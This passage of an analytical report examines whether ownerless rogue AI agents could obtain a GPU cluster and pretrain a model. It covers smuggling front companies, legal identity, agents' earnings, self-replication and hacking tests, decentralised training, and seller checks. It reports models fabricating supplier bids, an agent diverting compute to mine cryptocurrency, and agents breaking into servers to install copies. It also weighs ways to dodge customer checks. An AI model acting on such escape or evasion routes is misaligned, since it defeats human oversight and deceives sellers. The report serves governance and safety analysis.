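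To become a cluster, the GPUs still needed a fast network, power and cooling, and the baseboards also had to be built into servers. The shipments also came in batches. Hsu's first sale was worth $10.8 million, or about 470 GPUs, and Lui's order for 27 servers contained 216. A buyer would need about ten orders of Lui's size to fill one cluster. The court papers also don't show that one customer received everything. If Hao Global's GPUs went to five different companies in China, none of them got a cluster like DeepSeek's.

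At Earthmade's price, 256 servers cost $72 million, nearly ten times the cost of renting GPUs for a training run like DeepSeek-V3's. Chinese buyers had reason to pay that because they wanted to keep the GPUs for years and expected American sellers to refuse them. A rogue population that earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year, as METR thought possible, could also afford it, but would spend a large share of its income on one purchase that might be seized in transit.

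The prosecuted cases are presumably a small part of the trade. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimate has to rest on indirect evidence, and its range is very wide. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for almost five clusters of DeepSeek's size. Earthmade's 8,500 GPUs, spread over two years, would be at most 6 percent of CNAS's median for 2024.

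### From smugglers to ownerless agents

METR and Wijk expected rogue agents to get GPUs through front companies. The smuggling cases support part of this. One of the world's largest computer makers agreed to sell 2,400 GPUs to Hao Global, which had no assets, no history and a vacant office. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023 and was still fooling inspectors in December 2025. Earthmade's purchases ran over two calendar years. Both lasted much longer than the two months of DeepSeek-V3's training.

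A beneficial-owner check might not have stopped the smaller schemes, because they hid customers who didn't own the front companies. Hsu owned Hao Global, Lui owned Earthmade, and two of the defendants owned Janford Realtor. Each of these men could have presented a genuine passport and correctly stated who controlled the company.

Egan and Heim wanted sellers to ask about the source of a customer's money and the purpose of the GPUs, and these cases support that, because such questions had a better chance of exposing the buyers. Hao Global could not have explained tens of millions of dollars from China without giving itself away, and a vacant office suite could not have held 300 servers. The Super Micro indictment shows how such questions can fail, but an outsider would find that scheme very hard to copy, because faking the answers allegedly took a co-founder of the manufacturer, a manager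 in its Taiwan office, the buyer's executives and a warehouse full of replicas.

The same facts count against inferring that agents could do this too, because a person had to do nearly everything. Hsu travelled from Houston to North Carolina to look at the goods in person. Somebody had to sign for deliveries, rent warehouses, repack servers and talk to officials. The complaint against Yuan alone refers to five unnamed co-conspirators, in addition to the six inspectors and the warehouse workers. An agent could write the e-mails and the false paperwork, but it would need people for most of the rest. Whether it could hire them, or form a company, is a separate question.

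Involving people also makes a scheme easier to discover. An employee of Yuan's company talked to investigators, Lui's alleged partner e-mailed the servers' destination to a government official, and Sun made a deal with prosecutors. An agent might do better with helpers who each knew very little, since they would have less to confess. But they would also be less useful in a crisis. When the government detained the GPUs from New Jersey, Yuan and his associates invented a story to get them released, which would be difficult for helpers who didn't know what the goods were for.

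The lack of a court case in which an agent bought GPUs with hardly any human help proves little, because prosecutors can only charge people and companies. Every smuggling case that reaches a court therefore has people in it, and a purchase made with hardly any human help might leave nobody to arrest. But servers are heavy and people have to carry them into buildings, so the need for human help isn't just a product of how courts work.

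The missing cases could make the known ones misleading in other ways too. Undetected smugglers may be more careful than Hsu, in which case the prosecutions make smuggling look riskier than it is. Investigators are also more likely to notice a large scheme than a small one, so the known cases may be unusually big. Little public information exists about fronts that a supplier turned away at the first phone call. Without that information, nobody can work out how often a company like Hao Global succeeds.

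The smugglers had another advantage that an agent would lack. Their customers were in China, where American authorities can't seize GPUs from a data centre. Once a shipment arrived, the buyer could use it for years, even if the front company was later prosecuted in Texas or New York.

An ownerless agent would need a place where the authorities would leave its cluster alone after learning what it was. Wijk expected some country to keep looser rules, which might help with the purchase, but it is much less clear that any government would tolerate 256 servers that no one was accountable for. The Chinese authorities may not mind a local company breaking American export law, but they have their own reasons to object to an AI system that no one controls. The agent would therefore have to stay hidden until training finished, while the smugglers mostly needed to stay hidden until delivery.

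That makes the time limit tighter than it first appears. Agents stopped one of Hao Global's shipments four months after the company began buying. A rogue population using a similar front would have to order the GPUs, receive them in batches, install and connect them, and then train for two months. It might manage this if it could move into a building that already had power and cooling. If it had to build one, and took 14 months as IREN did for a site, construction would use up most of the time that even the longer schemes lasted.

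The hidden customers also brought the demand that made the schemes work, and they had money in ordinary bank accounts, engineers who could build a cluster and, presumably, data centres with space. They needed a front only to get around the American licence requirement. An agent would also need its front to handle everything else, from the electricity contract to replacing broken network cards at any hour.

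Renting would remove many of these problems, because the neocloud already has the building and the engineers. But the owner of the GPUs could switch them off at any point in the two months, so a renter would lose the smugglers' main protection. The prosecutions make it quite believable that a front company could get past a seller who mostly cares about being paid. But in each case a person with a real name signed the order, so the prosecutions don't show that a front could manage without people.

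## Whether an AI agent without an owner could act as the customer

To get a pretraining cluster, a rogue AI population would have to fill the role that people played in the smuggling cases. The customer must be able to legally enter into a contract and have an account with millions of dollars in it. Someone has to answer the seller's questions in the weeks before the contract and during the two months of training. A customer who buys servers also needs a building with enough power and people to install and repair the machines.

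AI agents have done small versions of some of these jobs in tests. But the researchers usually supplied the accounts, machines or legal identity, so there is much less evidence about whether an agent could get those on its own.

### A party to the contract

People and organisations such as companies can legally sign contracts, own property and sue, but an AI system cannot. Courts generally hold whoever deploys an AI system responsible for what it does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

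An ownerless agent has no deployer for a court to hold responsible, so if it signed a GPU rental contract in its own name, the seller would have nobody to sue for unpaid rent. The agent couldn't sue either, so a dishonest seller could keep an advance payment and deliver nothing.

A company would solve this problem if an agent could control one. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that US law might already allow this. In his example, a person sets up a limited liability company, a type of company whose owners (its "members") can write most of its internal rules. Under those rules, the company does whatever a certain piece of software decides. The person then gives up their membership. If the company survives without any human members, it can still sign contracts and own property, so the software can do these things through the company without being a legal person itself.

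The main objection is that these laws assume a company has members. Under the model statute that many states follow, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern considered this a default that the company's own rules could replace. Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, doubt that a court would read a gap in the statute as permission for a company that nobody owns. Other countries' laws can be less flexible, and a British company must have at least one human director.

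As of late 2026, no court seems to have decided the question, so Bayern's academic argument remains untested. Some American states, including Idaho and Utah, have passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons, but those laws may not affect his scheme, since the legal person in it is the company.

The dispute may not matter much for a single training run. Even if the critics are right about the 90 days, DeepSeek-V3's training took only 57. The practical obstacles would come up earlier, because a person has to set up the company and its bank will want to know who controls it. Under the American definition that Egan and Heim borrowed, a beneficial owner can be someone who exercises substantial control without owning anything, so showing that the company has no members wouldn't be enough to answer the bank.

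An agent would have an easier time with an ordinary front company whose human director does what the agent asks. That company's legal standing is not in doubt, and it can give the bank a true name.

### An account with millions of dollars in it

An agent can hold cryptocurrency without a bank, because whoever has a wallet's cryptographic key controls the money. Qu and colleagues regard such wallets as necessary for a "self-sovereign agent", which pays for its own operation and keeps running without human involvement. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on both technologies, calls it a common misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets an agent pay without a person approving each transaction, but an administrator can still shut down the servers the agent runs on. The survey also points out that agents can already use ordinary financial services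 through software.

The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because Qu and colleagues also think a wallet is only a first step toward independence. They describe four levels. At the first, an agent depends on a human sponsor for its money and accounts. At the second, it earns enough to cover its own expenses but still depends on one provider, who can switch it off however much money it has. At the third, it copies itself faster than anyone can remove the copies, and at the fourth, it also adapts its methods when conditions change.

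If a rogue AI population rents a pretraining cluster, its training is back at the second level, because one provider can stop the run.

Qu and colleagues also write that for an agent to support itself, its expected revenue over a given period has to cover the cost of tools, servers, transaction fees, failed attempts and running its model. To pretrain a model, the agent would also have to save the price of the cluster, around $7.7 million at the October index rate.

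The legal earnings reported so far are tiny. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, enough to rent one H100 for 73 hours. A thousand such agents would need about 38 weeks to pay for a training run like DeepSeek-V3's, assuming they had no expenses and that two million more blog posts a week didn't reduce what each agent earned.

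In *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with AI agents that run for months, an agent named sami collected its essays into a short book and put it up for sale. On day 85, a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned outside a task the researchers gave it.

In a more direct test, METR gave $5,000 and four days of internet access to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 and told it to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Qu and colleagues quote a 2.5 percent success rate for leading agents on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects.

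Newer models would probably do better, and four days is a short time to start a business. Still, the experiments make it unlikely that the agents of early 2026 could have earned the price of a cluster legally. They provide little evidence about fraud, because all of these agents were trying to earn money legally. The agents in METR's rogue replication scenario use invoice fraud, which researchers can hardly test on real companies, so there is no comparable figure for how much an agent could steal.

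Spending the money is a separate skill. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tests agents' payment decisions with small budgets and simulated sellers. Each model attempted each task once per configuration, and BlockRun, the company that built the test, also runs the service used to access the models. An agent that handles a few dollars sensibly could still do badly when a neocloud asks for millions in advance and offers a delivery date that depends on an unfinished building.

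### Weeks of questions

Before a neocloud provides 256 servers, its engineers and salespeople will want to discuss the network, the storage, the start date and the payment schedule. Much of this happens in writing, which suits an agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents used the company's chat system to list employees' belongings, make offers and close deals without checking back with the people they represented. Each agent acted for a known colleague, however, so everyone knew who would hand over the goods.

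Agents have more trouble when a job lasts for weeks. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, put one in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and later tried to sell them in the shop. It also scheduled the staff so badly that the shop had to close for three days.

A shop can survive mistakes like these, but a new customer for a scarce cluster has less room for them because the neocloud can sell to someone else. Human customers also make mistakes, though, and a salesperson might take a strange email as a sign of inexperience.

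*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests why agents do worse at this kind of work. Agents are best at programming, where they can run the code and quickly find out whether it works. They struggle where nobody can check an answer immediately, as in law, and with long plans, where early errors affect every later step. Renting a cluster involves both a legal agreement and a plan lasting months.

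Agents may also be willing to lie to a seller. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a test in which Andon Labs had several models run competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year, each instructed to make more money than the others. Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids and broke its agreements with rival agents. A false account of a company's business would be harder to sustain than a false bid in a simulation, which the other party only has to believe for a moment. The account has to hold up when the seller looks for the company's other customers, calls its office or asks to meet the engineers.

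A synthetic voice might get an agent through a phone call, but an office visit or a meeting at the data centre requires a person.

### People who sign, carry and repair

An agent that rents a cluster could perhaps manage with one or two people to sign the contract, open the bank account and meet the seller if asked. Buying a cluster takes many more people, because someone has to install 256 servers and the network between them. Even in Anthropic's early shop experiment, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock and bought it from wholesalers, people from Andon Labs did the much easier physical work of filling a refrigerator.

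A customer that cannot install the hardware itself can hire a data-centre company to do it, so the difficulty is again in signing contracts and paying. But the installers would then see the cluster, and their employer would want to know who was paying.

An agent could plausibly recruit someone to direct a company and sign a contract worth millions, though nobody seems to have tested this publicly. Plenty of people work for clients they have never met, and fraudsters already find people willing to lend their names and bank accounts. Wijk also expected rogue agents to find human helpers.

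There is some evidence that AI systems can persuade people. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes experiments in which larger models were better at changing people's views on political issues, and extra training for persuasion improved them further. But people risk nothing by changing their minds in a political conversation. A company director has to answer a bank's questions and may go to prison for a false answer, so the director would have to stay persuaded for months, even when questioned by suspicious people.

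Some people would help knowingly, for money or because the project appeals to them. Qu and colleagues imagine a developer releasing a self-sovereign agent as an open-ended experiment or for profit. They expect early versions to share their income with the developer, because that gives someone a reason to build them. If the developer also controls the agent's money, as in one of their designs, the agent effectively has an owner whom investigators can look for.

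Relying on a human director is also a risk for the agent. The director can legally move the company's money and could keep the $7.7 million meant for the cluster. If that happened, the agent couldn't go to the police or to court.

Each additional helper also makes exposure more likely. Suppose each helper has a 5 percent chance of giving the scheme away before training ends, independently of the others. The total risk is then about 10 percent with two helpers and 43 percent with eleven, the number of unnamed co-conspirators and inspectors in the complaint against Benlin Yuan.

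The 5 percent is invented, and helpers are not really independent, because investigators who find one can ask about the rest. Still, the calculation suggests why renting would suit an ownerless agent better than buying, even apart from the price.

### What self-replication tests measured

The most relevant published tests come from research on self-replication, in which an AI model sets up working copies of itself on other machines. AISI tracks this ability with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. Some of them test tasks the customer would have to do, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

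On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on the new machines and keeping their access.

That order is a little worrying, because a buyer has to obtain money and computing power. But the tasks are simplified, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The 60 percent also covers all 11 evaluations together, so it isn't the chance of passing an identity check. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try without instructions.

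These results are more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since. The larger gap is scale, because many sellers handle small purchases automatically but not an order for 2,048 GPUs.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether AI agents could spread copies of a model by breaking into machines. They told an agent to get into a vulnerable server and install a working language model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT models can't copy their own weights, so they installed a version of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

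| Model | Released | Runs | Refusals | Successes | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

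GPT-5.4 refused more than half of the time, which cut its success rate over all runs to 15 percent. But refusals wouldn't offer much protection against a rogue population running a downloadable model. AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained tendency to refuse. The best downloadable model in the experiment, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in a third of the runs it didn't refuse.

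The researchers also let that model spread through a chain of machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy attacked the next machine. The model made three jumps in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person stepped in after the first instruction.

Air and colleagues deliberately made the targets easy, giving each one simple flaw and no further defences. They had also set up all four machines with cloud providers beforehand, so people did the customer's part of the work and the experiment tested what an agent can do once the hardware is there. Each machine had a single GPU. The results support the worry that agents could seize computing power to run copies of themselves, but a pretraining cluster has about two thousand times as many GPUs.

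In October, Anthropic published tests of whether AI models could spread through poorly secured household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests with some of the security steps removed.

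Anthropic warned that small models might be able to spread without help by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, though it expected them to spread slowly. A population of models running on devices such as smart ovens would be hard to remove, but it would lack the hardware for pretraining and would still have to get a cluster from someone.

In one reported case, an agent took computing power for a purpose nobody gave it. Krueger (2026) writes in *Rogue AI is already here*, an opinion article in Fortune, that a Chinese agent diverted computing power on the system it was running on to mine cryptocurrency. Mining means doing calculations for a cryptocurrency network in exchange for coins, so it turns computing power into money that can be held without a bank account.

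Krueger says nobody knows why the agent did this and calls the researchers' public explanation confusing. He gives no figures for the computing power or the coins. If the report is right, the agent misused machines it could already reach. It didn't have to find a seller, pass a check or pay for anything, and the case doesn't show that it could have spent the coins on more GPUs.

None of these tests or incidents approaches the scale of a purchase that costs millions and takes months. No agent in a published experiment seems to have persuaded a real bank to open a business account, negotiated with a neocloud for a large cluster and stayed a customer in good standing until a training run finished. Success at each small task wouldn't show that an agent could do them all in a row while keeping its story consistent and the same money at stake throughout.

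Researchers could test part of this if a neocloud's managers let them send an agent to the sales department as the representative of a new company and stop just before the contract. The researchers would still have to supply the company, so the test would measure how well the agent answers questions, not whether it could obtain a legal identity or human helpers by itself.

### Registering agents

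Blycha and colleagues propose to close the legal gap by registering AI agents. Their scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would list an AI system in an official registry as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or organisations. Software would check the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms as the agent acted, and a responsible party could revoke the agent's authority.

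They argue that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but can't establish who is legally responsible for it. They want organisations to admit only registered agents. A neocloud that followed this rule would check the registration of any agent that placed an order to see who was responsible for it. An ownerless agent couldn't provide a truthful registration.

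Registration would help most with agents that admit to being agents. An agent that writes to a neocloud as "the purchasing manager" of a company would never present a registration, and the seller might have no reason to ask for one. Reid and colleagues point out that people can rely less and less on there being a human at the other end of an interaction. They add that agents on the open internet meet with no central authority over them, and that standards for identifying agents are still missing.

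Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and say that its basis in legislation and its testing in practice are still open questions. A registry could also attract fronts, who would register an agent in their own name for a fee and ignore what it does, much as a hired director might. The entry would at least give investigators someone to question, and anyone legally responsible for an agent's debts has a reason to watch what it buys.

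It may be more useful for a seller to verify the person behind a large order than to work out whether software wrote the e-mails. A company with an attentive owner can legitimately use an agent to buy GPUs, and many probably will. It is suspicious when a company's director can't explain the project or its funding without asking someone else first.

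## Whether scattered GPUs could replace a single cluster

A buyer who could pretrain a model on many small rentals joined only by the internet would face far fewer questions than one who orders 2,048 connected GPUs. Several groups have trained models in roughly this way, but the largest well-documented run used only about a seventh of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

### Why ordinary training fails over the internet

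In ordinary training, the GPUs combine their gradients at every step. The gradients of a model with 70 billion parameters fill 140 gigabytes at sixteen bits each. Sending them takes about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit line. It takes less than three seconds in an H100 cluster, where the network adapters carry about 400 gigabits a second.

Computing a step takes much less time than sending its gradients. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on servers with eight B200s. Each server completed 30 steps in 20 minutes, or one every 40 seconds. A server that had to spend 19 minutes sending gradients after every step would compute for about 3 percent of the time. The real wait would be longer, because the usual way of combining gradients moves about twice their volume over each participant's connection (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., *Agora*, 2026).

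Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second would take 5,000 years, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The same formula gives about 160 years for one-gigabit lines and sixteen-bit gradients.

Breakdowns are the other obstacle. Each training step has to wait for every machine to finish, and standard training software expects the same machines from start to end. If one disappears, the job stops and the operators restart it from the last saved copy. Avraham and colleagues point out that even Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 H100s in a professional data centre, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If machines came and went every few minutes, the run would hardly advance between restarts.

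### Training apart and merging occasionally

The most widely used solution is to exchange updates much less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that works in rounds. Every site starts a round with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the text for many steps, up to about 500. The sites send each other nothing during these "inner steps".

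Each site then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average the differences:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

M is the number of sites, θ_start is the shared model at the start of the round, and θ_m is site m's model at the end of it. An "outer optimiser" treats Δ as a single large gradient and uses it to update the shared model once. If it simply subtracted Δ from θ_start, the result would be the average of all the sites' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so the updates grow larger when successive rounds change the model in the same direction. Every site then receives the new shared model and starts the next round.

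With eight workers, this method did as well as ordinary training in Douillard and colleagues' tests while communicating 500 times less. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 500 steps at 40 seconds each take five and a half hours, so a 19-minute transfer afterwards takes up only about 5 percent of the total time.

Letting sites train for so long without exchanging updates can make the model worse, so later methods also shrink the updates. SparseLoCo, which Lidin and colleagues used, divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096. From each block, a site sends only the 64 largest changes, each rounded to two bits, plus twelve bits for its position. That takes 896 bits per block, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 in a full 32-bit update. The site keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

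Another improvement, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and sends them one at a time while training continues, but the sites still have to keep pace with each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes DiLoCo's merging step as still bandwidth-heavy and easily disrupted by slow or failing machines.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that doesn't require sites to keep pace with each other. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for more, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. In tests with eight groups of chips, the method produced models of up to 9 billion parameters that were about as good as conventionally trained ones. In a simulation of the failures expected among 1.2 million chips, it kept 88 percent of the computing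 time useful, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that can continue with fewer machines. The real experiments used far fewer chips.

### What developers have trained so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes two kinds of developer interested in these methods: large companies that spread a run over several of their own data centres, and communities that train a model over the internet. Google DeepMind (2026) reports a run of the first kind, which trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a much larger hypothetical run, with a dozen sites using 10 gigawatts in total. A hidden buyer could not get sites like those, so the community runs are the better comparison.

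| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Most hardware at one time | Efficiency | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 14 servers with 112 H100s | computing 82% of the time | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 20 contributing sites with at least 8 B200s each | computing 94.5% of the time | about 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | about 60 volunteers' machines and 44 of the company's | 63% of an H100 cluster's output per unit of computing power | 3.1 × 10^22 |

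Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo, merging updates after every 100 inner steps and rounding them to eight bits. Each round took about 38 minutes of computing and 8 minutes of merging. Lidin and colleagues at Covenant AI merged after every 30 steps and report an average wait of only 70 seconds, although their model was seven times as large.

That wait seems too short for the assumed internet speeds. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits a second takes more than two minutes, and downloading 19 others at 500 megabits a second takes another ten. The sites probably had faster lines, as data centres usually do. Even with twelve minutes of waiting per round, the sites would have spent about 60 percent of the time computing, so slow lines would have delayed the run but not prevented it.

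Covenant-72B is also a reasonably good model by older standards. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, though it did worse than Llama on some other tests. Earlier models trained over the internet were much weaker. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent, and the first version of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model by Nous Research, scored 24.2 percent, about what random guessing would score with four answer choices.

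0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's claim to the largest run. In a press release, the company says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over one-gigabit connections, in collaboration with China Mobile. As of March 2026, it had only just begun a public retraining and had promised to release the results. Parameter count alone is a poor measure, because anyone with enough memory can train a huge model briefly and get something useless.

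A hidden buyer who rented every machine would have an easier technical job than these projects did. Covenant AI had to test whether contributors' updates improved the model, and Pluralis had to cope with 607 departures. A renter controls its own machines, and data-centre servers rarely disappear without warning. But both organisers were known companies that ran their projects in public. The people who lent them GPUs could be strangers, but that doesn't show that the organiser could be one too.

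The runs also needed skilled supervision. Covenant AI's engineers changed the training schedule when fewer contributors turned up than planned, and again late in the run when progress stalled. An ownerless agent would have to notice and fix such problems itself.

### Reinforcement learning is easier to scatter

Some larger-sounding projects trained an existing model further through reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Many machines can generate attempts independently, using a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. They only have to send back the text and scores, but they need new copies of the model from time to time.

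Epoch AI gives INTELLECT-2 as the largest decentralised example. It combined the output of more than 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that someone else had already pretrained. The machines generating attempts at problems used four times as much computing power as those doing the training. A rogue population could use this approach to improve a model it already had, but not to create a new one from scratch.

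### How small a rental can be

In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, each site holds a complete copy of the model. At the twelve bytes per parameter that DeepSeek used, a 10-billion-parameter model needs 120 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s. A 72-billion-parameter model needs about 860 gigabytes, which takes eleven H100s (in practice, two servers) or one server of B200s. Covenant AI saved more GPU memory by moving data the GPUs weren't using into the server's ordinary memory.

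A buyer could train a model like Covenant-72B on rentals that are each well below the 32 GPUs Nebius provides without approval. But DeepSeek-V3 needs about 8 terabytes of GPU memory, or roughly a hundred H100s, so each site would need thirteen eight-GPU servers. They would need a fast network between them because the model's experts exchange data at every layer. The original 2,048 GPUs would become about twenty connected clusters of 104. Each cluster would be much easier to buy than the whole, but still large enough to involve a salesperson.

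Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research avoided putting a full copy of their model on every machine by splitting it into seven consecutive stages and giving each machine only one. Each batch of text passes through the stages in order, and corrections return along the same path. The data sent between stages would normally overwhelm a home internet connection, so the researchers designed the model to shrink it to a hundredth of its usual size. Machines holding the same stage also average 5 percent of their parameters every 20 steps to keep their copies from diverging.

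Volunteers could take part with a single 24-gigabyte card, and more than half of their machines used RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, which held about 30 percent of the computing power, plus four machines in each of the other stages. At this run's pace, matching DeepSeek-V3's computation in 57 days would take nearly 8,000 machines. A larger model would help somewhat, because computation grows faster than communication as layers get wider, but nobody has shown that the method works on a model close to DeepSeek-V3's size.

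### How large a run is possible

Lidin and colleagues' figures imply that training Covenant-72B took about 80 days and 260,000 B200-hours. At late November's implied price of $9.52 an hour, those hours would cost about $2.5 million. Training a model of the same size in two months, with as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 used, would require about 150 sites like those that trained Covenant-72B, compared with an average of 17 in that run.

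Adding sites makes training less efficient. Epoch AI bases its estimate of this loss on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), which measured how DiLoCo behaves at different sizes. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computation. If the trend continued, twenty sites would need about 1.8 times as much computation to match one cluster, and 10,000 sites would need six times as much. With twenty sites, a DeepSeek-V3 run would cost around $14 million instead of $7.7 million. Newer methods may lose less, since Douillard, Rush and colleagues found hardly any loss with eight groups of chips.

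Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't limit decentralised training runs soon, and that finding enough GPUs is the harder problem. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest conventional ones. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, but Epoch AI didn't expect them to catch up this decade.

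Epoch AI looked at other projects that pooled many people's hardware to see how far the growth could go. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, six or seven times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Hardware worth as much as the Bitcoin network's could do a hundred times more. But Folding@home was a popular public project, and Bitcoin pays its participants. A population of agents in hiding would have trouble attracting either kind of support.

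Recent growth also looks slower than the long-run average. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the computation used in a run grew eightfold, or about fivefold a year. This comparison covers only two runs, and someone may have finished a larger one since, but it gives little reason to expect the gap to close quickly.

Scattered GPUs can therefore handle the smallest of the three sizes of run today, the one that takes tens of GPUs, though a buyer can rent that many in one place. Runs that take a few thousand GPUs are just beyond what anyone has demonstrated. Covenant-72B took about half the GPU-hours of Olmo 3.1 32B, the smallest of the three examples in that class, if a B200 counts as two or three H100s. A skilled team could probably manage twice Covenant-72B's GPU-hours now. Training DeepSeek-V3 across twenty sites looks technically plausible, but it is a much bigger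 model than any that anyone is known to have trained this way. Scattered GPUs can't handle a frontier run, the largest of the three sizes.

### Many small orders or one large one

Someone using scattered GPUs wouldn't need to order GPUs with a fast network between them, which is the warning sign Egan and Heim recommended. A single eight-GPU server running at full power for 80 days looks like many other customers' servers. The marketplaces that accept cryptocurrency also become more useful, since they don't have to supply thousands of GPUs at one site. Epoch AI sees a general problem for regulation, because rules that rely on finding large data centres would miss models trained outside them.

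However, each additional order is another chance for a seller to refuse or report the purchase. Suppose a single order for 2,048 GPUs had a 50 percent chance of being refused or reported. The chance of at least one refusal or report would be the same for 20 smaller orders if each had a 3.4 percent chance, and for 150 orders if each had a chance of about 0.5 percent. These percentages are only illustrative, but the risk per order has to be very low before 150 small orders are safer than one large one.

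A refusal matters less than a report, because the buyer can try another seller and the newer training methods keep going when a site drops out. The pipeline at Pluralis slowed down when many contributors left at once, but its training loss recovered within a few thousand steps. Losing one rental out of twenty would remove little more than 5 percent of the computing power.

A report could do much more damage, because the sites have to stay in contact. Each one regularly sends data to the others or to a shared store, and in Covenant's run every participant could see where the others kept their updates. An investigator who got into one site of a similar network might find the rest, along with a complete copy of the unfinished model. Payments from a single account could also link the orders.

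Small orders would also suit an ownerless agent because they involve less human contact. But if the agent opened every account through the same front company, sellers who compared records could add up the orders. The law determines whether sellers have to look for such patterns. Using a different person for each account would avoid this problem, but at the invented 5 percent risk per helper used earlier, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one of twenty helpers would expose the scheme.

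## What the law requires sellers to know about their customers

No American law in force in December 2026 seems to require sellers of computing power to verify the identity of every large customer. Their existing duties come mostly from export controls and concern a customer's ties to China and other listed countries. The newest duties apply only to data centres outside the United States. If a customer with no such ties rents 2,048 GPUs in Texas, the seller can decide how much identification to require.

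American companies also have to avoid dealing with people and organisations under sanctions, so many sellers check customers' names against the government's lists. This check only catches customers who give a listed name.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The United States came closest to a general duty in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The idea came from an executive order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. The order responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers for their attacks and had often moved on by the time investigators arrived.

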